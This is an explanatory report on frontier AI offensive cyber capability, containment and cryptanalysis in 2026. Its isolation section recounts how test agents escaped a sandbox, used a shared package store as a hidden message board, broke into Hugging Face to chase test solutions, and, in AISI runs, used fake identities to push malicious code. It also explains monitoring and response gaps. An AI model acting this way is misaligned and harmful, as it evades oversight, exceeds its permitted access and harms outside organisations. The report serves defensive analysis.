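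AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. Public versions have safeguards meant to stop people from using them for attacks, so an ordinary customer could not get the same result just by asking. But the company under attack has no control over those safeguards. They also matter less once someone releases an open-weight model of similar ability, because users can remove its safeguards and run it without a provider being able to stop them. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. The gap was wider on the ranges than on short exercises, so that estimate may be too low for whole attacks. Haigh expects open models to reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Safeguards on closed models therefore give companies perhaps a year to improve their own networks.

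AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for the models' capability, since better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve the results. But the findings are not a floor for what the same models would achieve against a real company, because its updates and security staff might stop them.

Haigh gave the NCSC's interpretation of the result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British business networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters. He warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation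 today, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

The evidence suggests that the best current models will often break into a network that has good controls but nobody responding to alarms, at a price that would deter almost no one who wanted the design. It does not show that no network can keep them out.

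### What counts as hardened

OpenAI had reached a similar view of its own model some months earlier. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which precautions a model needs, has a Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches this level if it can find and develop working zero-day attacks of all severity levels against many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

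In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra, which was still in development. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. By September it had classed Astra as Critical, partly because of a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Descriptions of known flaws may have been in the model's training data, so OpenAI built another test from serious flaws that had only recently become public. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra discovered and used two zero-days during that test that were not part of it.

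Those two discoveries are stronger evidence than the perfect score. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on an IT company's blog, reports that Astra scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the preceding three months. The drop from 100% suggests either that the older flaws were easier or that Astra's familiarity with them had helped a good deal. Still, an attacker who can turn about two in five new flaws into working attacks would worry any company that takes weeks to install updates.

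In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports testing the model on real, off-the-shelf systems. Astra completed 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the hardest category, and Irregular found that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular still judged that people could use the model to put real systems at meaningful risk.

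Much of the apparent conflict between this and the Critical rating, whose conditions both refer to hardened systems, comes from different uses of "hardened". AISI calls Zero Energy hardened although one of Windows' main protections was off. Irregular reserves "fully hardened" for targets that Astra could not break. OpenAI's conditions leave a lot of room for judgement about how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" system must be. All three organisations may be right about what they observed. A company assessing its own network would do better to compare its controls with those in each test than to ask whether the network is "hardened".

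The Irregular results also suggest that the remaining distance matters. Between Sol and Astra, the number of completed challenges rose two and a half times, but the count in the hardest category stayed at zero. A few very strong defences can apparently hold while weaker ones around them fail, though Zero Energy also held against Sol and then fell to the next model.

### When somebody is watching

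Judging by the arithmetic, the most important question is how often anyone notices an attack, and these results don't answer it. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines but had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and act on them. AISI's earlier ranges had even fewer defences.

Irregular's tests included separate exercises in evasion, which means avoiding detection. Astra succeeded in 52% of these and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51%. In the same single model generation, success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%, while evasion barely improved. If that difference persisted, money spent on detection would hold its value better than money spent on making each step of an attack harder. But two models are too few to establish a pattern, and developers may have put less training into evasion so far.

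Detection may also be a particular problem for agents that work the way the Astra models did on Zero Energy. They made progress by running experiments, and many experiments fail. A failed experiment only wastes tokens on an unwatched range, but on a watched network it may also produce an odd login or a burst of strange traffic, which security teams look for. An agent could experiment less and think more, but it would then learn about the network more slowly.

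In one published test, AI attackers faced an automated defender, built by the robot security company Alias Robotics, that closed connections and changed network rules during attacks. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up, and that no attack succeeded in several military-style configurations. The company was testing its own technology and promotes it in the same article. The article also treats Mythos as recent news, which suggests that the attackers were weaker than the Astra models. Even if the results are taken at face value, the protection varied widely between set-ups. At a 55% success rate, an attacker with three independent tries has about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once.

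According to Diario TI, Haigh thinks that attacks like those on Zero Energy would be detectable, but that detection is useful only if the defenders react in time. A security team that works office hours would mostly learn of such an attack too late to prevent the damage. If GPT-6.2 Astra started on the company's network at six in the evening and worked at the pace it showed on the range, a median run would end at about 9:24 the next morning, shortly after the staff arrive, and the fastest run would end before midnight. If the attack started on a Friday evening, even the slower GPT-6 Astra would finish a median run by Sunday lunchtime.

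### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and they have some advantages. They can read their own source code, test their own machines without hiding, and fix the flaws they find. Those fixes last, so attackers have to keep finding new flaws.

The first large measurement of automated software repair came in August 2025, at the end of a two-year contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The organisers planted 70 flaws in software. The seven finalist teams found 54 of them and repaired 43, at $152 per fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. In the previous year's semifinal, teams found only 37% of the known flaws. These systems are now old, and their successors presumably do better.

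A $168 break-in is enough to steal the file, while a $152 fix removes only one flaw, so the similar prices don't make attack and defence evenly matched. If repairs succeed at the contest's rate of 43 out of 70, and an intruder's route depends on three particular flaws, all three survive only about 6% of the time, so even imperfect repair protects very well against a single route. But if the network has twenty such routes with no flaws in common, the chance that at least one survives is about 69%. Repair therefore protects best in networks with few routes.

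British government bodies have since tried newer models on their own systems. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to look for set-up mistakes in a staging copy of their research platform, kept separate from the live one. One model found a five-step weakness for less than £150, and the whole exercise cost under £1,000. The staff then fixed the problems. Two other pilots have used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws across government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. That figure is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how many flaws remain, or how many of the 1,000 an attacker could have used.

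Finding flaws does not seem to be the main bottleneck for most organisations. In the year to August 2026, 337 incidents needed the NCSC's support. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, which summarises the NCSC's annual review for that year, says that most successful attacks still relied on familiar weaknesses. Even intruders linked to foreign states often used flaws for which a patch existed but had not been installed in time. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four well-known routes. These include deceptive messages and the misuse of valid accounts, which better bug-finding would do little to prevent.

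Friction works against defenders when they have to fix flaws. An AI system may write a fix in minutes, but somebody still has to check that it breaks nothing, find every machine that needs it and interrupt whatever those machines are doing. An attacker's agent doesn't have to do any of this. Haigh now recommends that organisations fix flaws in exposed systems within hours rather than days. A bank may manage that, but a hospital with a scanner that depends on discontinued software often cannot. If such equipment faces the internet, Haigh advises replacing it or taking it offline.

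According to techUK's summary, the NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain the most from AI in defence, while those with old technology and little money fall behind and become more attractive targets. The review also concludes that people cannot fix flaws by hand as fast as machines can find them, and that the lasting remedy is technology designed from the start to rule out whole classes of flaw. The most ambitious version is software with machine-checked proofs. Replacing existing systems will take many years.

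Records of real attacks provide limited evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders. The AI use that the NCSC had observed in attacks by August mostly made known methods faster and cheaper, and none of it enabled a new class of attack. But OpenAI had not yet released either Astra model. More AI-assisted attacks were reported to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may be due to victims getting better at recognising and reporting such attacks, but only an abrupt change in reporting could explain all of it.

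On present evidence, AI has probably helped attackers more than defenders at the many organisations that are slow to install security patches and have nobody on duty at night. AI could well help defenders more at the minority with few exposed systems, fast patching and a team that responds at any hour, but no public test has yet tried the Astra models against such an organisation. The company with the unreleased design could meet that standard, at least for the server that holds the file, by taking the server off the general network, leaving almost no software on it and paying someone to respond to its alarms at any hour.

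## What isolation failed to contain in 2026

A company can isolate a file from intruders by taking its server off the general network, and an AI developer can use isolation to keep an agent away from everything else. Developers do this when they test a new model's hacking skills, because they often switch off its safeguards to see everything it can do. In 2026, agents in several of these tests acted against real organisations. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox that the company had tested and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

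### What each kind of isolation depends on

A sandbox confines a program by limiting which operations it can request from the underlying computer. A container, one common type, shares the core of the operating system with other programs on the same machine. A virtual machine shares less because software imitates a separate computer. Both work only if the software enforcing the separation has no flaw that the agent can find and exploit.

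A program on a closed network may still be able to reach the internet through a service it is allowed to contact. For example, a firewall might block an agent from the internet but let it contact a software package store that downloads new packages from the internet. If the agent can make the store send a request on its behalf, the agent has a route out. Engineers therefore have to check every chain of connections that starts at the sandbox, including those through services that look harmless on their own.

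Giving each system its own credential (a password, key or similar token that proves a program may use that system) limits how far a break-in spreads. An intruder who steals one credential can get into only that system, unless someone has reused the credential or stored others beside it.

Full physical disconnection, often called an air gap, is the strictest form of isolation. Data then moves only when somebody carries it, however skilled the agent is. The protection therefore depends on who enters the building, what they carry in and out, and whether they act on what the agent writes. An air gap is also burdensome. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports an argument by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, whether in Iowa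 or elsewhere. Adler doubted that the added safety would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

### How the agents got out

The test that led to the break-in, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container, and separate network controls were meant to keep the container off the internet. Agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own research network. Many runs shared a single credential for the store.

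OpenAI had given the agents that shared credential, which weakened their isolation before any of them had hacked anything. During a training run in May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and soon agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were using the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the store.

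On 26 June (all times are UTC), agents took administrator control of the store. It crashed on 4 July under the volume of their activity, and OpenAI then took it offline, withdrew the shared credential and blocked the route to administrator control. The rebuilt store came online early on 6 July, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, but the agents found another and were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuild.

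On 9 July, two agents, working independently, each took full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. One of them then tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent bypassed them through the package store.

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from those 198. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up, and some looked for help online. Hugging Face concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a different explanation. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but they had read that the test also checked how a model got its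 answer, and they kept attacking to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public data set and posted them on the message board. Agents used these credentials and some zero-days in Hugging Face's data-processing system to run their first command on one of its servers at 16:07 on 11 July. Within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of servers that run as a unit). They ran code on a total of 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Fortune (2026), the agents also hacked four other services.

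Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved AISI's Zero Energy range in November, also took part. One Sol agent reproduced an attack the research model had already worked out, and another used a credential from the message board. When agents can share discoveries, a barrier has to withstand the most capable one, because weaker agents can repeat what it finds.

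Separate credentials did little to limit the damage at Hugging Face. Agents broke into servers and collected keys to the company's private network, cloud accounts, source code and internal messaging. Each system had its own credential, but an intruder on the right server could read many of them.

Some barriers inside Hugging Face did hold. When one Sol agent tried to use a server's credential to gain wider read access, the system denied the requests. Agents also submitted a change to a private code repository, but it never reached the live product. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its platform or the software it publishes. Modal, a cloud company where agents had taken over one customer's application, confirmed that its isolation between customers had worked.

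### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through a combination of signals in its monitoring, which used a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise. The last agent action that it later recovered took place at 14:14 on 13 July, about 46 hours after the first command on its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company did not know which model was behind the attack. By then, it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and reported the incident to law enforcement.

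Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

Schneier also quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 agent actions between 9 and 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of them failed. Failed actions can reveal an intruder, but Hugging Face recovered these from logs in a separate sandbox that the agents used, so its own alarms may have registered only some of them.

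Safeguards on commercial models then slowed the investigation. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, the safeguards blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

OpenAI took longer to find out. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. Its first alert about the new activity, which concerned suspicious behaviour inside OpenAI, came at 12:03 on 19 July, 11 days after agents had regained internet access. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of one of the machines that ran the package store, and gained administrator control of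 a research cluster. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as when OpenAI found out that it was responsible.

OpenAI's alarms had given earlier warnings, but people misinterpreted them. One of its teams saw both the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to agents using the store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The crash of 4 July led to a proper investigation, but the people in charge did not realise how much the agents were communicating, and testing resumed within three days.

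This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's claim that its present monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI improved that monitoring using knowledge of this incident, so detecting the same events is weak evidence that it would detect the next incident. An earlier alert also helps only if somebody then stops the test, which nobody did on 27 June.

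### Broken barriers and missing ones

Competent engineers built and tested OpenAI's sandbox but still lost control of it because of flaws nobody had known about. That incident is direct evidence of what agents can break. Several other incidents in 2026 sounded similar but don't provide such evidence, because the agents faced no barrier.

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system where agents were trying to solve a cyber range. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

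AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so no agent needed to break out of the sandbox, and none tried. The incident is therefore evidence of how agents behave when nothing stops them, not of how strong sandboxes are. Nine of the ten runs appear to have involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model, and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Because the runs were not independent, 9 in 43 is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way.

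The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. This approval step was an authorisation gate, where a separate person or device must approve an action before it goes ahead. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic checked its past tests and found three in which Claude had entered real outside systems, according to 程's *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains that Anthropic's models did not technically escape, because someone had accidentally given them internet access. 程 also reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 entered a real website during a test, read information and changed a database. This could mean that a barrier failed or that none existed, depending on what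 restrictions Meta had placed on the test.

If agents broke a well-made barrier, the developer needs to strengthen the design or give the agents less to attack. If the barrier was missing, the existing design might have been good enough, and the developer needs to check that it is in place. OpenAI needed to do both after its July incident, because agents used zero-days as well as a shared credential and passwords that Hugging Face users had left in public.

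The distinction matters less, however, for estimating how often agents will escape isolation. People often make configuration mistakes, and many do no harm because nobody finds them. A persistent agent with a hard task searches for such mistakes, so the same rate of human error becomes more dangerous as agents improve.

### What OpenAI changed, and what it cost

OpenAI removed the package store from the affected research environment and rebuilt the compromised cluster. It based the new design on the assumption that agents may take over any single program, service or server. Untrusted code must run inside a virtual machine. The sandbox and the whole cluster have independent network controls, so one break-in should not be enough to open a route to the internet.

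OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how security precautions slowed the company's work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold, and much of the work on Astra was waiting for more secure environments. Monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing the monitored models use.

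OpenAI also removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models, which now practise browsing on an "offline world" of stored web pages. On 20 September a model got out through a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. The environment lacked a barrier even though OpenAI had just rebuilt it for isolation. This time the monitoring caught the escape, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI paused frontier training again until 1 October, bringing the two pauses to about 25 days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has also held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

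During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of its strongest agents attack its own isolation, using hundreds of billions of tokens, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. Some agents escaped their virtual machines, and others found ways to communicate through shared hardware. A few outside connections remained for services such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI as saying the agents found flaws in "almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access.

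That result supports the premise that every complex system contains a usable flaw, at least for services connected to the outside. It also means that removing only some connections achieves little. If, for example, nine in ten such services have a usable flaw, a route out is almost certain with ten services. The chance is still 99.9% with three and 90% with one, so the large gain comes only from removing the last service.

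OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections, TechCentral.ie reports. The company relies on detecting any attempt to use those connections. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI has since fixed many of the flaws the agents found. But the test used today's agents, and OpenAI accepts that stronger models may find weaknesses they missed.

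The isolation therefore works mainly by delaying an escape until somebody can stop it, so response time is critical. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm; otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. A central system called Control Room can halt a model within 35 seconds of the decision. The software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before the model produces any output. If Control Room fails, the most advanced research models stop.

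Almost all of that hour is spent noticing and deciding. Cutting the 35 seconds to zero, as OpenAI plans, would therefore make little difference unless the monitor issues the order itself, which it can do. An hour is shorter than the 13 hours the agents took to spread through Hugging Face, and than the five hours or so of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy. But the hour starts only when the monitoring detects something. In July, the agents had been on the internet for 11 days before OpenAI received an alert that it acted on.

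Other organisations are also restricting access. Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, and AISI is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test. None of them has adopted full physical disconnection, for reasons similar to Adler's. Disconnection is easier for the company with the unreleased design, because its engineers can work on the file without a package store, stored web pages or thousands of experiments. Putting six engineers in a room with a disconnected computer also costs far less than moving a research staff to Iowa.

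## What cryptography and proof can guarantee

A thief can still steal a disconnected computer. If the engineers have encrypted its disk, the thief gets only scrambled data and needs a secret key to recover the design. Unlike with the company's other barriers, anyone can calculate how much work it would take to break the encryption by trying every key. Mathematical proof can also rule out whole classes of software flaws. Both guarantees hold no matter how skilled the attacker is, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

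### Why a short key can resist a strong opponent

A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1. Every added bit doubles the number of possible keys but adds almost no work for the owner. A 128-bit key fits in 32 characters, yet there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take about 10^19 years, several hundred million times the age of the universe. With a 64-bit key, the same search would take about seven months.

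Greater speed helps the attacker little. Making a key 20 bits longer cancels the advantage of a machine a million times faster, because it multiplies the number of possible keys by 2^20, or about a million. Greater intelligence doesn't help an attacker guess a key that a machine picked at random, because the key has none of the patterns found in passwords people choose. A nearly correct guess also doesn't show the attacker that it is close.

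Physics also sets a minimum energy cost for some computing steps. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release heat of at least *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Erasing a bit 2^128 times would therefore take at least 10^18 joules, or about 280 terawatt-hours, roughly as much electricity as the United Kingdom uses in a year. That is expensive but not impossible, so Landauer's limit alone does not protect a 128-bit key. (A real search would need far more energy, since testing one key takes thousands of steps and actual chips use much more than the minimum for each.)

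Performing 2^256 erasures would take at least about 3.5 × 10^56 joules, the energy that nearly three trillion stars like the Sun would emit in ten billion years. This minimum falls in proportion to the computer's temperature, and a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid it. But trying all 2^256 keys at a trillion a second would still take more than 10^57 years.

Quantum computers could shorten the search for a key. An algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996 finds one key among *N* in roughly √*N* steps, so a 128-bit key would take about 2^64 steps and a 256-bit key about 2^128. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum computer can do much better if it can only test keys. Doubling the key length therefore restores the original margin.

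### The part that nobody has proved

These figures show how much work it takes to try every key. That amount is a hard limit, but it protects the file only if the attacker has no quicker method. For nearly all encryption in use, no one has proved that a quicker method doesn't exist. Cryptographers believe there is none because many capable people have looked for one and failed.

The one exception is encryption with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that the scrambled text then reveals nothing about the message except its length. Every possible message of that length fits the scrambled text equally well, so even unlimited intelligence couldn't identify the right one. People rarely use this method because the owner has to deliver and protect a key as large as the data.

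Ordinary encryption comes in two kinds. A symmetric cipher, such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), uses the same key to scramble and unscramble data. A public-key scheme uses a pair of keys, one public and one secret, which lets strangers communicate securely and sign documents digitally. The two keys are mathematically related, and attackers can exploit that relationship. In RSA, a widely used public-key scheme, anyone who can split a large public number into its two prime factors can work out the secret key. Known factoring methods are much faster than trying every possibility, so RSA keys commonly have 2,048 bits, while AES keys have 128 or 256.

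In 2026 the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). HAWK was a candidate for standardisation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and experts had missed the weakness in two rounds of review over two years. HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier research had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in its lattice would permit an attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry until the model did.

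The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The supervising researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

Anthropic says the attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, so users would need keys twice as long for the same security. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. But longer keys would have removed much of HAWK's appeal, and its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack in July, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* (2026).

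Mythos Preview made less progress against AES. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's security margin. The model sped up the best attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, or eight to ten bits. The attack still requires the target to encrypt 2^105 texts of the attacker's choosing. At a trillion texts a second, that would take more than a trillion years.

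At first the model did not attempt the problem, responding that AES was the most-studied cipher of its kind and nothing easy remained to find. A researcher had to prompt it several times to look for new ideas, after which it ran for days and generated about a billion tokens. The episode weakens one common reason for trusting a cipher, a long record of failed attacks, because that record may partly reflect people who gave up early. It also gives some new evidence that AES is secure, because a serious automated effort produced only a modest gain against a weakened version.

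Other cryptographic schemes have held up less well against AI models. On CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, five models each broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in the easier tier and between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes in the harder one (The Hacker News, 2026). Ciphers that few people have studied are probably the most vulnerable.

Checking a claimed shortcut can take longer than finding it. The model found the AES result in a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. The HAWK attack was far easier to check. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys (*Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, 2026).

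### What is still safe to use

Factoring records also fell in 2026. By September, researchers working with Claude had factored the 270-digit challenge number RSA-896, 16 days after the 260-digit RSA-260 was factored. By the usual formula for the best published factoring method, a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work as RSA-896. The record therefore poses no direct threat to ordinary RSA keys, though a better method could.

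On 30 November, after days of rumours that AI had broken modern encryption, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. One paper gives a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. The algorithm overtakes older attacks as lattices grow in a particular way, but only at sizes far beyond those the standards use. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports that, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of independent cryptographers, even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number far larger than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe, would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards.

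The papers still changed Anthropic's confidence in lattices. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic said that its long-term confidence in structured lattices, on which both standards rely, had fallen. Structured lattices have extra regularity that makes encryption more efficient but gives attackers more to exploit. The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in lattices without that structure.

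A more serious disclosure followed within a week, on 5 December, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced that both companies, working separately, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so more careful programming cannot remove them. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They have not named the vulnerable schemes, published their methods or said how much an attack would cost, so outsiders cannot check either claim.

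The weaknesses probably concern one or both of the older public-key families, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Both companies are bringing forward the replacement of their own older cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* reports that on 3 December Google and Mozilla announced a move away from P-256, a widely used public-key standard based on elliptic curves. The recommended remedy, moving to post-quantum cryptography, replaces those families but leaves AES in place.

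There is no publicly known practical attack on full AES, or on ML-KEM and ML-DSA at their standard sizes. Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* notes that the lattice attack does not affect SLH-DSA, a signature standard built on different mathematics. RSA and elliptic curves no longer warrant the same confidence. Quantum computers already threatened both in the long run, and the December findings may have added a threat from ordinary computers.

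Replacing cryptography takes years because organisations first have to find every device and program that uses it. US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 for the rest, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If the lag in mathematics is similar, other people could rediscover the weaknesses years before the migration ends. NIST has since promised an earlier timetable, without giving dates.

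Waiting to upgrade encryption is especially risky for secrets that must last. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A hospital's patient records would still be sensitive in 2029, whereas a thief who recorded a company's encrypted plans for a product that goes on sale this Friday would gain nothing by reading them then.

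*The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies cite in their statement, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing legitimate research, because adversaries could make the same discoveries. A pause protects users only if no rival gets there first, and defenders learn nothing in the meantime. But continuing the research produces findings that someone could steal, and the companies say they have restricted access to them.

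The review group recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker must break both. Suppose, for illustration, that each scheme has a 5% chance of failing while a secret still matters. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. Two schemes that both use structured lattices would give much less protection, since one discovery might break both. The group also advises building systems in which people can replace a scheme quickly, in case the conjecture proves false.

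### Hard problems and powerful AI

Cryptography is part of computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Trying every key takes exponential time, which means each small increase in key size multiplies the work. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Many planning and scheduling problems are NP-hard.

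Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* (2014) disputes the claim that computational complexity will keep AI weak. Some critics argue that if useful tasks take exponentially more work as they grow, a far more intelligent machine will do only slightly better than people. Branwen responds that the theorems have little bearing on typical problems, that good approximations are often enough, and that a machine can use more hardware or solve a different problem that serves the same purpose. Humans face the same mathematical limits, so the limits do not explain why a machine should stop near the human level.

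A problem can be hard in the worst case but easy in the cases that arise in practice. The satisfiability problem is to set true-or-false variables so that every condition in a list holds. With 100 variables, there are 2^100 possible settings. Yet engineers routinely solve cases from chip design with a million variables, using programs that exploit regularities in those cases. Satisfiability is NP-hard, which means only that no polynomial-time method works on all cases unless every NP problem has such a method.

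Approximation helps with many problems too. A delivery company that cannot find the shortest route through 1,000 towns can usually find one only a few per cent longer, which is good enough. This doesn't work for every problem. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, lists a new result showing that it is hard even to approximate the closest point in a lattice to a given position. The result again concerns the worst case, so it does not prove that lattice-based encryption is secure.

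Branwen also argues that a small advantage can decide a contest. If looking one move further ahead doubles the work of planning, a machine with a thousand times its rival's computing power can plan only about ten moves further ahead. That may be a small gain for so much extra computing power, but it is usually enough to win.

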